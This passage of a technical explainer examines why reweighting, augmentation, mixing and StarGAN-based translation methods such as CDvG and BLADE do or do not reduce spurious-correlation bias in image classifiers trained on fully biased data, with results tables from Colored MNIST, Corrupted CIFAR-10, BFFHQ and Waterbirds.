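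Other methods fell just as far. BPA, which clusters the training images and weights them by cluster, went from 54.52% to 10.08%. ReBias, which uses prior knowledge of the type of bias to design a biased auxiliary model, went from 70.47% to 14.64%. So knowing roughly what kind of feature to avoid was not enough here, at least in the way ReBias uses that knowledge.

The drop was smaller on the other benchmarks, partly because the methods started from lower accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF fell from 25.58% to 15.88%, slightly below standard training's 16.05%. On BFFHQ, where Jung and colleagues report accuracy on conflicting faces only, LfF fell from 58.07% to 39.67%, and standard training from 52.40% to 37.93%.

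DisEnt, a feature-swapping method that builds on LfF, gave conflicting images in Corrupted CIFAR-10 a smaller share of the total weight as they became rarer, and accuracy fell along with that share. The weights did not fully make up for the scarcity even when some conflicting images remained.

Jung and colleagues added LfF's weights to their own method, which trains on generated images as well as real ones. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 7.57 points when 0.5% of the real images were counterexamples, but by only 0.80 points when none were.

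### Four methods on fully biased benchmarks

Seo and colleagues compared more of these methods at 0%, using the same networks and validation procedure as for standard training, so no conflicting image influenced which version of a network they kept. They tested LfF; LfF+BE, a later refinement of LfF; DeNetDM, which exploits a link between a network's depth and the features it learns; and SoftCon, a contrastive method. Contrastive methods train a network to give similar internal representations to chosen pairs of images. SoftCon favours pairs that share a label but differ in the bias feature, and fully biased data have no such pairs. Each cell gives accuracy on conflicting test images, then on aligned ones.

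| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.56% / 99.96% | 37.96% / 99.32% | 20.03% / 97.32% | 21.74% / 95.09% |
| LfF | 1.13% / 99.98% | 39.52% / 97.88% | 30.35% / 83.45% | 39.91% / 83.47% |
| LfF+BE | 0.66% / 100.00% | 34.20% / 90.53% | 40.12% / 71.62% | 63.11% / 48.37% |
| SoftCon | 0.12% / 100.00% | 39.40% / 99.30% | 23.63% / 97.81% | 25.68% / 94.96% |
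| DeNetDM | 0.01% / 100.00% | 49.13% / 99.07% | 17.04% / 95.37% | 21.70% / 94.78% |

On the digits, all four methods failed completely. This agrees with Jung and colleagues' result for LfF but not with their result for SoftCon, which reached 34.06% unbiased accuracy on fully biased Colored MNIST. If about a tenth of their test images were aligned and SoftCon got all of those right, it must have got roughly 27% of the conflicting ones right, compared with 0.12% here. Differences in the training settings or data might explain the gap. The choice of checkpoint doesn't, because even the checkpoint that did best on conflicting test images reached only 1.35% in Seo and colleagues' experiments. Until someone finds the cause, neither figure is a reliable estimate of SoftCon's accuracy without counterexamples.

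Some of the changes on the photographs are large, and the largest is for LfF+BE on Waterbirds. It got 63.11% of the conflicting birds right, almost three times as many as standard training and more than guessing would. But it got only 48.37% of the aligned birds right, which is worse than guessing.

With two classes, one can work out from these figures how closely a network's answers follow each feature. Let *a* be its accuracy on aligned images and *c* its accuracy on conflicting ones, both in per cent. A wrong answer on a conflicting image is the answer that the background suggests. If half of the images are aligned, the answers therefore match

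$$\text{the bird in }\frac{a+c}{2}\,\%\text{ of cases},\qquad \text{the background in }\frac{a+(100-c)}{2}\,\%\text{ of cases}$$

With standard training, the network's answers match the bird in 58.4% of cases and the background in 86.7%. With LfF+BE, they match the bird in 55.7% and the background in 42.6%. LfF+BE removed the network's reliance on the background, and even slightly reversed it, but did not improve its recognition of birds. A debiased classifier should do well on both kinds of image, but this one does little better than chance overall.

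The weights may cause the reversal. If the biased network has its highest losses on waterbirds whose background looks more like land, those images get the most weight, and the other network could learn from them to associate land-like backgrounds with waterbirds. This explanation is a guess, but it would produce the pattern in the table. The failure would be easy to notice, because a network that gets half of the aligned test images wrong should do about as badly on aligned validation images.

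LfF without the refinement is a milder case. On Waterbirds, its answers matched the background in 71.8% of cases and the bird in 61.7%. Its reliance on the background fell by 15 points, but its recognition of the birds improved by only about three, and some photographs with weak backgrounds could account for that gain. On Dogs and Cats, LfF's accuracy rose ten points on the conflicting images but fell almost 14 on the aligned ones, so its mean accuracy dropped from 58.7% to 56.9%.

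DeNetDM's result on BFFHQ is the best evidence of real debiasing in the table. Compared with standard training, DeNetDM raised accuracy on conflicting faces by 11 points and lost only a quarter of a point on aligned ones, so its answers followed age more closely. It still got just under half of the conflicting faces right, about what guessing would achieve. On the other three benchmarks, it did no better on conflicting images than standard training. The method relies on an assumption about how depth affects which features a network learns, and that assumption seems to suit age and gender in faces better than digits, pets or birds.

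## Why do ordinary augmentation and sample mixing fail?

Reweighting can't fill an empty group, so an obvious next step is to make new images for it. Data augmentation trains a classifier on altered copies of its training images, and an altered copy could show a combination that the originals lack, such as a green 0. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, found that varied counterexamples help more than repeated ones. On Colored MNIST, a network reached 67.19% unbiased accuracy when half the images in each batch conflicted with the bias but came from a small pool. Another network reached 77.97% with only 1% conflicting images per batch, drawn from a pool about five times as large.

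An augmented image is a counterexample if the augmentation changes the bias feature, keeps the intended feature and assigns the right label. The original label is usually still right, because the bias feature never determined it. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) includes this property in its definition of a bias, under which a frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still labelled a frog.

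The change must also weaken the link between the bias feature and the label. Darkening every digit changes its colour, but the dark red digits are still all 0s and the dark green digits all 1s. If every image instead gets one copy in the other colour, all four groups contain 1,000 images and colour no longer predicts the label. Turning a red 0 into a red 1 also works, as long as the label changes with the shape.

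### Crops, flips and colour distortion

The most common augmentations leave the bias feature in place. A mirrored photograph of a waterbird on water still shows a waterbird on water. A crop may remove some of the water, but it can't replace it with forest, and it may cut off part of the bird. Mirroring can also damage the intended feature, since a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2.

Seo and colleagues used random crops and flips on all their photographs, so standard training's accuracy of 20% to 38% on conflicting photographs already includes any benefit from them. Jung and colleagues added crops, flips and a contrastive loss that paired altered copies of the same image to standard training on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Unbiased accuracy rose from about 16% to 18.29% at a ratio of 0%, but fell from 41.12% to 31.13% at 5%. They explain that the altered images are still biased. The contrastive loss may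 have made this worse, because two crops of a blurred dog are both blurred, and a network can match them by the blur.

Colour distortion, which shifts or removes an image's hues, can break the link in the digit example. The shifts have to be large enough for both digits to appear in the same range of colours. Removing the hues by converting to greyscale is less reliable, because a common formula makes pure red about 30% as bright as white and pure green about 59%, so a classifier could still tell the digits apart by brightness.

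Using colour distortion assumes that colour is irrelevant to the label, which is information from outside the training data. Jung and colleagues left it out of their method because most of the biases they studied involve colour. The same distortion would ruin a classifier meant to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. It would also do little for BFFHQ, because changing an image's colours leaves the correlation between age and gender intact.

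### A hint about the type of bias

ReBias, the method that Bahng and colleagues propose, uses a similar hint without altering the images. The user picks a class of models that can hardly see anything except the bias. For colour and texture, these are networks that look only at small patches of an image. Training then penalises the main classifier *f* for giving outputs that depend statistically on those of a patch model *g*:

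$$\min_f\Big\{L(f)+\lambda\,\max_g\big(\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g L(g)\big)\Big\}$$

*L* is the training loss, and λ and λ<sub>g</sub> are constants. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the dependence between the two models' outputs and is zero if they are independent.

On fully biased data, the two terms for *f* conflict. If *f* and *g* both classify every training image correctly, each one's output determines the label, so their outputs can't be independent. A few bias-conflicting images would let *f* be right where *g* is wrong. Without them, the penalty can only favour classifiers whose outputs vary differently from *g*'s within each class.

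A hint about the bias was enough in a toy example. Bahng and colleagues made perfectly biased data with three classes, using one number for the intended feature and one for the bias. A standard network reached 55% accuracy on unbiased test data. ReBias reached 89% when its biased models received only the number for the bias, so the hint was about as exact as possible.

On fully biased Colored MNIST, however, ReBias did little better than standard training. Jung and colleagues measured its unbiased accuracy at 14.64%. Small patches show pieces of the digit's outline as well as colour, so the hint is less exact than in the toy example, though this may not fully explain the result. ReBias beat standard training by between five and six points on two other datasets, reaching 21.93% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 43.47% on the conflicting faces of BFFHQ.

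### Blending random pairs

Mixup, another common augmentation, blends two randomly chosen images *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* and their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label is a list of class probabilities. Suppose that a red 0 and a green 1 contain the same amount of ink and that λ is 0.7. The blend's ink is 70% red and 30% green, and its label is 70% "0" and 30% "1". A classifier that measures the share of red ink therefore predicts the label exactly, so colour is as predictive as it was before mixing. The same is true if both images are red 0s, because the blend is red and its label is 0.

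The same is true of any linear classifier *f* that fits the original labels, whatever feature it uses:

$$f(\tilde{x})=\lambda f(x_i)+(1-\lambda)f(x_j)=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j=\tilde{y}$$

Mixup often lowers accuracy even when the training data contain some counterexamples. When 0.5% of the images are counterexamples, only about 1% of random pairs include one. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *SelecMix* that adding mixup to standard training on Colored MNIST raised unbiased accuracy by about one point at that ratio but lowered it by four to six points at ratios of 1% to 5%. On BFFHQ, accuracy fell from 56.20% to 52.80%.

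### SelecMix

Augmentation methods designed for biased data mostly rely on images that conflict with the spurious correlation. *A2 Adaptive Augmentation for Effectively Mitigating Dataset Bias* (2022) reports that augmenting only those images significantly improves classification, but a fully biased training set contains none.

SelecMix, the method of Hwang and colleagues, blends "contradicting pairs" of images. The two either share a label but differ in the bias feature, like a red 0 and a green 0, or share the bias feature but differ in label, like a red 0 and a red 1. The method starts with an image, probably an aligned one, and looks for a contradicting partner. The blend gives the partner at least half the weight and takes the partner's label. A red 0 blended with a red 1 partner becomes a slightly smudged red 1 labeled 1, which is a new counterexample.

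As Hwang and colleagues note, every contradicting pair contains at least one conflicting image. Fully biased data therefore have no such pairs, but SelecMix still selects images to mix. It isn't given the colours, so it trains an auxiliary network to rely on whatever feature is easiest to learn and uses that network to compare images. It then picks the least similar image with the same label or the most similar image with a different label. For a red 0, the least similar 0 is still red and the most similar 1 is still green. Blending the red 0 with that green 1 gives an image that is at least half green and has the label 1, so the dominant colour still predicts the label.

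The search also depends on the bias being easier to learn than the intended feature. Hwang and colleagues warn that if it is not, their method could make a classifier rely more on the bias. They add that their benchmarks meet this condition by construction.

### Swapping features inside the network

Lee and colleagues' 2021 method, which some papers call DFA and others DisEnt, recombines features rather than pixels. Two encoders turn each image into two lists of numbers, one meant for the intended feature and one for the bias. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the bias lists among the images in a batch. If the encoders have separated the features, the shape numbers of a red 0 may now be paired with the colour numbers of a green 1. The pair keeps the label 0, so it passes all three parts of the test.

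The separation step needs conflicting images. The method trains and weights the two encoders in the same way as LfF's two networks. Lee and colleagues write that the encoder for the intended feature learns mainly from the few conflicting images. When there are none, the weights do not direct that encoder towards shape, and both lists may describe colour. If they do, swapping replaces only the second copy of the colour, and the classifier can still predict the label from the first.

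Swapping too early has a similar effect. On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 1%, the two encoders reached 74.03% without swapping. Swapping from the start lowered this to 72.29%, while swapping after a delay raised it to 81.73%. A delay helps if the encoders are gradually separating the features, but in fully biased data they may never separate them.

### Attacking a biased model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that makes a network give a wrong answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *BiasAdv*, use such changes to make counterexamples. They train a biased network with parameters φ alongside the main network, whose parameters are θ, and look for an altered image *x̃* that maximises

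$$L(\tilde{x},y;\phi)-\lambda\,L(\tilde{x},y;\theta)$$

The first term rewards changes that mislead the biased network. The second penalises changes that also mislead the main network, to preserve the intended feature. The altered image is added to the training data with its original label.

People see almost no difference between the altered picture of an old man and the original. Lim and colleagues argue that it can still substitute for a picture of an old woman, because the main network represents altered images much as it represents real conflicting ones. But they trained the networks for that comparison on data with some conflicting images, and the ratio of such images in their experiments ranged from 0.5% to 12%.

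The method needs the two networks to rely on different features. If both have learned colour and give the same probabilities, the expression reduces to

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\tilde{x},y;\theta)$$

At λ = 1, the value used for Corrupted CIFAR-10, the search objective is zero for every altered image, so there is nothing to maximise. At λ = 0.5, the value used for BFFHQ, the method only attacks the main network. Lim and colleagues tested this kind of attack alone on BFFHQ at a ratio of 0.5%. It lowered accuracy on conflicting faces from 54.07% to 50.68%, while their full method raised it to 57.73%.

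### Results without counterexamples

Seo and colleagues tested all three methods at a ratio of 0%, using the same validation procedure as for the reweighting methods. Each cell gives accuracy on conflicting test images, then on aligned ones.

| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.56% / 99.96% | 37.96% / 99.32% | 20.03% / 97.32% | 21.74% / 95.09% |
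| DFA | 0.81% / 100.00% | 35.12% / 97.96% | 23.81% / 91.20% | 37.95% / 90.49% |
| SelecMix | 2.22% / 99.93% | 39.20% / 92.20% | 32.38% / 72.30% | 54.66% / 84.22% |
| BiasAdv | 2.88% / 99.97% | 40.66% / 99.06% | 15.41% / 95.12% | 23.59% / 94.02% |

On the digits, all three methods stay below 3% accuracy on conflicting images, well below chance. Seo and colleagues ran these baselines themselves to compare them with their own method, which edits photographs using text instructions, so the baselines might have done better with other settings. But Jung and colleagues found much the same for DFA, measuring 11.65% unbiased accuracy on fully biased Colored MNIST, slightly less than with standard training.

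SelecMix's result on Waterbirds is the exception. If half the test images are aligned, its answers match the bird 69.4% of the time, up from 58.4% with standard training, and match the background 64.8% of the time, down from 86.7%. Unlike LfF+BE on the same benchmark, SelecMix got better at recognising birds while relying less on the background. Its accuracy was still only slightly above 50% on conflicting images, and it fell 11 points on aligned ones.

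Neither paper explains why SelecMix partly works here, but the backgrounds probably matter. Each digit class has a single colour, whereas landscapes vary. Water with trees behind it looks a little like land, and the auxiliary network may pick such pictures as partners. These pictures would be weak counterexamples, even though every waterbird in the training set is on water. DFA uses LfF's weights, so it may have benefited in the same way. Alternatively, blending may make the background harder to recognise. A waterbird picture blended with a landbird picture can be almost half forest and still have the label "waterbird", while the colour of a blended digit remains easy to recognise. Blending random pairs under SelecMix's labelling rule would show how much the choice of partner matters.

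The gain is also fragile. When Seo and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on conflicting test images, SelecMix got 83.71% of the conflicting birds right but only 27.94% of the aligned ones. By the same calculation, its answers then matched the background in 22% of cases, so the network had largely learned to choose the opposite class to the one associated with the background. On Dogs and Cats, even the checkpoint chosen without conflicting images matched the species in only 52.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% for standard training. Fur brightness is part of the animal, so blending two pictures to obscure the fur also obscures the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

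## Can a generator trained on the biased data make the missing examples?

SelecMix and feature swapping build new examples from parts of existing ones, and both need conflicting images to find the right parts. An image generator might be able to make a green 0 without them, but training one on the biased data and generating more 0s won't work, because every 0 in its training data was red. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) makes use of this limitation. It trains a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, on biased data and generates images one class at a time. These images mostly reproduce the biased look of each class, so the method uses them to train a deliberately biased network, which then helps find real conflicting images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) instead uses diffusion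 models to make several classifiers rely on different features.

Image translation alters a real image to look like a member of another class. If it turns a red 0 green but keeps its shape, the green 0's original label is still correct. Two methods, CDvG and BLADE, make counterexamples this way, and both build on a translation system called StarGAN.

### How StarGAN works

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is a method for changing attributes of face photographs, such as hair colour or apparent age. It divides the photographs into domains, such as "blond" and "black-haired", and trains one network to convert an image from any domain to any other, without before-and-after pictures of the same person.

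StarGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), so it trains two networks against each other. The generator *G* takes an image *x* and a target domain *c* and returns an altered image *G*(*x*, *c*). The discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated, and its second output, the domain classifier *D*<sub>cls</sub>, estimates which domain the image belongs to. The domain classifier learns from real images and their domain labels, as an ordinary classifier would.

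The generator minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{adv}}\;-\;\lambda_{\text{cls}}\log D_{\text{cls}}\big(c\mid G(x,c)\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\big\lVert x-G(G(x,c),c')\big\rVert_1$$

The adversarial term *L*<sub>adv</sub> is low when the discriminator classifies the altered image as real. The classification term is low when the domain classifier assigns the altered image to the target domain. The generator also translates the altered image back to its original domain *c′*, and the reconstruction term measures how far the result is from *x*, pixel by pixel. Choi and colleagues added this term because the other two don't guarantee that the generator preserves the rest of the image. They set λ<sub>cls</sub> to 1 and λ<sub>rec</sub> to 10.

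*CerfGAN* (2018) reports that without the classification term, the generator returns images very close to its inputs. The changes it makes therefore depend largely on what the domain classifier has learned to recognise.

### Why the colour changes and the shape stays

Jung and colleagues' method, CDvG (contrastive debiasing via generative bias-transformation), trains StarGAN on the biased data with the class labels as domains. In the digit example, one domain contains red 0s and the other green 1s. The domain classifier is trained on the same task as a standard classifier and tends to learn the same easy feature, colour. To move a red 0 into the domain of 1s, the generator only has to make it green. Changing the shape as well would barely lower the classification term and would make the original harder to reconstruct.

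The idea came partly from a known failure of CycleGAN, an earlier image-translation system. When CycleGAN is used to turn apples into oranges, it can produce an apple with the colour and texture of an orange. Although this isn't a good picture of an orange, it could be useful for training an apple classifier.

The adversarial term works against this outcome. All the real images are red 0s and green 1s, so a discriminator that classified whole images accurately would reject a green 0 as fake. To get past it, the generator would have to turn the red 0 into a green 1, which would make the original label wrong. StarGAN avoids this, possibly because its discriminator scores small patches of an image separately, and a patch of green stroke looks much the same in a 0 as in a 1.

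If so, a generator that is better at its original task may be worse at making counterexamples. StarGAN v2, a later version, has a discriminator with a separate real-or-fake output for each domain. Jung and colleagues found that StarGAN v2 focused strongly on the bias feature once they replaced this discriminator with a domain classifier. The modified version raised CDvG's accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 42.75% to 47.80% at a ratio of 5%, although its network is about six times as large.

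### Checking what the generator changes

Jung and colleagues first tested the domain classifier on unbiased versions of Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ while StarGAN trained on the biased versions. The classifier's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on aligned images but stayed low on conflicting ones, so it was relying on the bias feature.

They then tested the generator's output with two other networks, which they had trained on unbiased data. The bias classifier *C<sub>B</sub>* identifies the bias feature, and the signal classifier *C<sub>S</sub>* identifies the intended feature. For an image translated to a randomly chosen class *y′*, they measured

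$$\text{bias loss}=\mathrm{CE}\big(C_B(G(x,y')),\,y'\big),\qquad \text{signal loss}=\mathrm{CE}\big(C_S(G(x,y')),\,y'\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the generator translates a red 0 to class 1 and returns a green 0. The bias classifier recognises the colour of class 1, so the bias loss is low. The signal classifier still sees a 0, so the signal loss is high.

On Colored MNIST, the bias loss quickly fell to zero while the signal loss rose rapidly, which fits this pattern. On BFFHQ, the bias loss was also lower than the signal loss, but the gap was fairly small. The generator added pink lips and eye make-up to some faces and thick eyebrows and beards to others. It also changed features other than gender, and many of the results don't look like real photographs.

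The check compares the signal classifier's answer with the target class *y′*, so a high signal loss shows that a 0 did not become a 1, but not that it is still a 0. A shapeless green blob would also give a high loss. Comparing the answer with the original label would show how often the intended feature survives. The final results don't show that it survives in the faces, but they do for the digits, because a classifier could hardly learn to recognise 96% of digits from images in which the shapes were lost.

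### How CDvG trains the classifier

When StarGAN is ready, Jung and colleagues stop training the generator and use it to make images for the classifier. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It picks a class at random and translates the image to that class.
2. It crops the original and the translation at random and, except for digits, may mirror them.
3. It trains the classifier to give both images the original label.
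4. It pulls the two images' internal representations together with a contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss for an original *i* and its translation *j* is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine similarity of their representations, *k* runs over all the other images in the batch, originals and translations, and τ is a constant, here 0.01. The loss is low if a red 0 is more similar to its own green copy than to anything else in the batch. A network that represents only colour can't achieve that.

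If every translation changes the colour perfectly and preserves the shape, the classifier no longer trains on fully biased data. With ten classes, a tenth of the translations stay in their own class and keep their usual colour, so 55% of all images, including the originals, are aligned and 45% are conflicting. With two classes, the split is 75% to 25%. Even 25% is far above the share of conflicting images at which standard training fails badly on the digits.

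Jung and colleagues also combine CDvG with LfF by applying LfF's weights to the classification losses of both the originals and the translations.

### What BLADE changes

Arora, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *BLADE*, keep the idea of translating the bias but modify both the generator and the classifier's training.

StarGAN gives the generator its target domain as extra image channels that hold the same number at every pixel. BLADE instead uses an encoder, a small network that turns a reference image from the target domain into a list of numbers called a style vector *z*. The generator applies this vector through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), in blocks placed before each layer that enlarges the image:

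$$\text{AdaIN}(h,z)=a(z)\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+b(z)$$

Here *h* is one channel of the generator's internal representation, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the whole image, and *a* and *b* are learned linear functions. AdaIN comes from work on transferring artistic styles between pictures. Because it scales and shifts a whole channel at once, changing a colour or texture everywhere is probably easier than redrawing an outline. That would suit Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, but it also builds in an assumption about what kind of feature the bias is.

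To train the classifier, Arora and colleagues add up four losses with equal weight.

| Loss | Images it uses | What makes it low |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of translations | each image translated to a different class | the classifier gives the original label |
| Classification of refined images | a blend of each original and its translation | the classifier gives the original label |
| Alignment | each original and its translation | the original is more similar to its own translation than to those of other images |
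| Bias regularisation | the whole batch translated to one class | the images have dissimilar representations |

If the program turns every digit in the batch green, a network that represents mainly colour will represent them all alike, and the bias regularisation loss will be high. But the loss also pushes apart the representations of two green 0s, although they share a label, so it can only be useful alongside the classification losses.

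Refinement reuses LfF's weight, here written ω, which is a biased network's share of the combined loss that it and the main classifier have on an image. In BLADE, ω also sets how much of the original *x* remains in the blend:

$$x_{\text{ref}}=\omega x+(1-\omega)x'$$

where *x′* is the translation of *x*. The loss on the refined image also has the weight ω.

Suppose that a red 0 has a loss of 0.01 under the biased network and 0.09 under the main classifier. Then ω is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the red, green and blue values of a pixel in the stroke are (1, 0, 0) in the original and (0, 1, 0) in the translation, the refined pixel is

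$$0.1\times(1,0,0)+0.9\times(0,1,0)=(0.1,\,0.9,\,0)$$

The digit is now almost entirely green, and its label is still 0. If the classifier's loss on this refined image is 0.5, the image adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the total loss.

The score is meant to protect real counterexamples. A real green 0 usually has a high ω, so it stays mostly green and keeps most of its weight. Otherwise, the generator might turn it red and remove the conflict. Arora and colleagues tested the score on Colored MNIST at a ratio of 5%. They counted images with an ω of 0.5 or more as conflicting, which classified 99.1% of 55,000 images correctly.

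The refinement can do harm when the data are fully biased, since there are no real counterexamples to protect. A red 0 with losses of 0.002 and 0.001 has an ω of 0.67. Its refined version is two-thirds red and counts for more than the almost green one above, so it teaches the classifier to associate red with 0.

### Results at a ratio of 0%

The table gives unbiased accuracy for the first two benchmarks and accuracy on conflicting faces for BFFHQ. The figures for standard training and CDvG alone are from Jung and colleagues, and the others are from Arora and colleagues.

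| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 12.53% | 16.05% | 37.93% |
| CDvG | 96.16% | 28.44% | 48.80% |
| CDvG with LfF | 96.48% | 29.24% | 49.57% |
| BLADE | 96.92% | 48.18% | 55.56% |

The improvement on the digits is very large, and none of the reweighting or mixing methods came close to it without counterexamples. BLADE beats CDvG only slightly on the digits but by almost 19 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10, even when CDvG uses LfF's weights.

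The results for BFFHQ are harder to interpret. CDvG is about as good as guessing, and BLADE is slightly better. Jung and colleagues also give a second set of results for CDvG at 0%, measured at the end of training: 95.97% for the digits, 31.24% for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 42.80% for BFFHQ. By these figures, CDvG's gain over standard training on BFFHQ is about five points rather than eleven. Standard training has exactly the same figures in both sets, which is hard to explain if the sets differ only in when training was stopped. ReBias's gains of five to six points over standard training on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ also almost disappear in the second set, where it gets 14.40% and 38.73%.

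Another possible explanation for BLADE's result on BFFHQ is that the dataset has only two classes. BLADE never translates an image to its own class. With ten digits, a 0 can therefore take any of nine other colours, so colour is a weak predictor of the label. With two classes, every image must be translated to the other class. If the translation works perfectly, every young woman acquires male features and every old man acquires female ones, so gender predicts the label as reliably as before, but in reverse. A classifier could then learn "male means young", which would be right for every conflicting face and wrong for every aligned one.

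The alignment loss may discourage this, because it ties each translated face to the original. But accuracy on conflicting faces can't distinguish a classifier that has learned age from one that has partly learned reversed gender. Accuracy on aligned faces would help distinguish them, since a classifier that relied on reversed gender would do badly on those faces. CDvG is less exposed to this problem because it also trains on the original faces and lets half the translations stay in their own class.

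Both methods have also done well on data with several bias features, though not at a conflicting ratio of 0%. One test used digits with one colour on the left and another on the right, with conflicting ratios of 1% for the left colour and 5% for the right. When both colours conflicted with the label, BLADE classified 92.31% of the test digits correctly, compared with 5.20% for standard training. When both were aligned, its accuracy was 90.50%, compared with 100% for standard training. CDvG had a smaller margin on Biased MNIST, which combines five bias features. Its accuracy was 49.48%, compared with 36.8% for standard training and 48.6% for the best other method. With several biases, the generator has to change all of them, and training does little to make it change one that the domain classifier doesn't use.

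### Which parts of BLADE help

Arora and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ratios of 0.5% to 2%, but not at 0%. They first trained only on translated images, then added the other parts one at a time.

| Training | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated images only | 45.71% | 46.25% | 47.66% |
| + refinement | 49.06% | 52.42% | 55.71% |
| + alignment | 49.93% | 53.28% | 56.74% |
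| + bias regularisation | 51.64% | 54.63% | 57.76% |

Refinement gains 8.05 points at 2% but only 3.35 at 0.5%, which makes sense if it mainly protects real counterexamples. At 0% it may add little or even lower accuracy. At 2%, adaptive refinement was clearly better than using the original images in place of refined ones (50.42%) or random mixup (53.31%), but the data at that ratio included real counterexamples for it to protect.

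The translated images account for most of BLADE's final accuracy. With these images alone, BLADE reached 45.71% accuracy at the 0.5% ratio, compared with 26.24% for CDvG without its contrastive loss. Part of the difference may arise because CDvG includes the original images in its classification loss, while this version of BLADE does not. The generators and training settings also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

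One comparison does include a ratio of 0%. When Arora and colleagues replaced their generator with the standard StarGAN, BLADE's accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 fell from 48.18% to 43.34%, so the new generator adds about five points. They compare this result with 31.50% for CDvG at 0%, but Jung and colleagues' main results give 31.50% for a ratio of 0.5% and 28.44% for 0%. BLADE with StarGAN is still about 15 points above the 28.44% figure, and that advantage must come from the way BLADE trains the classifier or from other settings.

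In an ablation of CDvG on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with no counterexamples in the training data, adding translated images to standard training raised accuracy from 16.04% to 24.25%, and adding the contrastive loss as well raised it to 28.44%. Without translation, the contrastive loss gained only about two points, so most of the improvement depends on translation.

### Why the digits are a poor guide

Training on unbiased data gives a rough ceiling for these methods. Nam and colleagues measured 96.41% on Colored MNIST and 80.00% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 after such training, though their datasets and settings may differ a little from those used for BLADE. BLADE reaches the ceiling on Colored MNIST. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it closes about half of the gap between standard training and the ceiling, and CDvG with LfF closes about a fifth.

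The digits are unusually easy to translate because their colour can be changed almost independently of their shape. Replacing red with green loses nothing about the shape and leaves no red behind. The corruptions in Corrupted CIFAR-10 include fog, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression, and some of them destroy detail. If all the dogs in the training set are pixelated and all the ships are foggy, translating a dog to the class of ships should remove the pixelation and add fog. But the generator can't recover detail that the pixelation has destroyed. It may add fog without removing the pixelation, in which case pixelation still predicts the label "dog".

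A translation therefore has to remove the old bias as well as add a new one, and the bias classifier's loss mainly measures whether the new one is present. The contrastive loss doesn't solve this problem, because any pixelation that remains in the translation helps the network match it to the original. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may not fully translate the bias, but argue that the contrastive loss compensates. Its four-point gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 suggests that it helps overall, though not necessarily in this way.

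StarGAN's reconstruction term can even favor translations that keep traces of the original bias. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes how CycleGAN, when it turned aerial photographs into maps, encoded information about the photographs in the maps as a faint high-frequency pattern, which it could then use to reconstruct the photographs. StarGAN also has to reconstruct the original image, using the translated image and the label of the original domain. The label specifies pixelation but not how the pixelated picture looked in detail. Encoding those details in the translation would lower the reconstruction loss, and a classifier might be able to read them even if people can't. Training a network to identify the original corruption from translated images alone would test for this.

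The weight of the reconstruction term also matters. Both teams set it to 500 for Colored MNIST instead of the usual 10. A high weight favours small changes, which helps preserve the digit but could also preserve the bias. Someone with only fully biased data would have no test set to show which weight works, and would probably have to choose one by looking at the translated images.

Biases in photographs are usually more like the corruptions than the colours. Removing the water behind a bird requires inventing a new background, and changing the gender of a face may also change its apparent age. The results near 50% on BFFHQ are consistent with this difficulty, so the scores of over 96% on the digits are weak evidence that the methods would work on photographs.

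### When the intended feature is easier to learn

Jung and colleagues say that CDvG needs no bias labels or knowledge of the type of bias, and Arora and colleagues say much the same of BLADE. But both methods assume that the bias feature is easier to learn than the intended one, an assumption that Jung and colleagues state when they define the problem. This is outside information, and by the two-worlds argument the methods must do badly where the assumption is false.

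If the task is to classify colour, shape is the bias feature. The training set still consists of red 0s and green 1s, but the labels are "red" and "green" instead of "0" and "1". StarGAN gets the same images in the same two domains, so it learns the same translation and turns a red 0 into a green 0. The method keeps the original label, so the classifier trains on a green 0 labelled "red". Only shape consistently fits these labels, so the classifier learns the bias feature.

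The accuracies in the table limit how well the methods could do in this case. If a tenth of the Colored MNIST test images are aligned, BLADE's 96.92% accuracy for shape means that its accuracy for colour is at most 13.08%. Standard training was almost perfect when Nam and colleagues made colour the label, so BLADE would make the classifier fail at a problem that standard training can solve.

When the two features are about equally easy, the generator may change both. This could happen on BFFHQ, since the preference for gender over age that Scimeca and colleagues found on other faces was much weaker than the preference for colour in drawings. If the generator turns a young woman into an old man, the image keeps the label "young", which is now wrong. If this happens to half of the translated faces, their labels carry no information about age. If someone trained a gender classifier on the same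 photographs, the generator would make women look like men, but the training set would still label them "woman".

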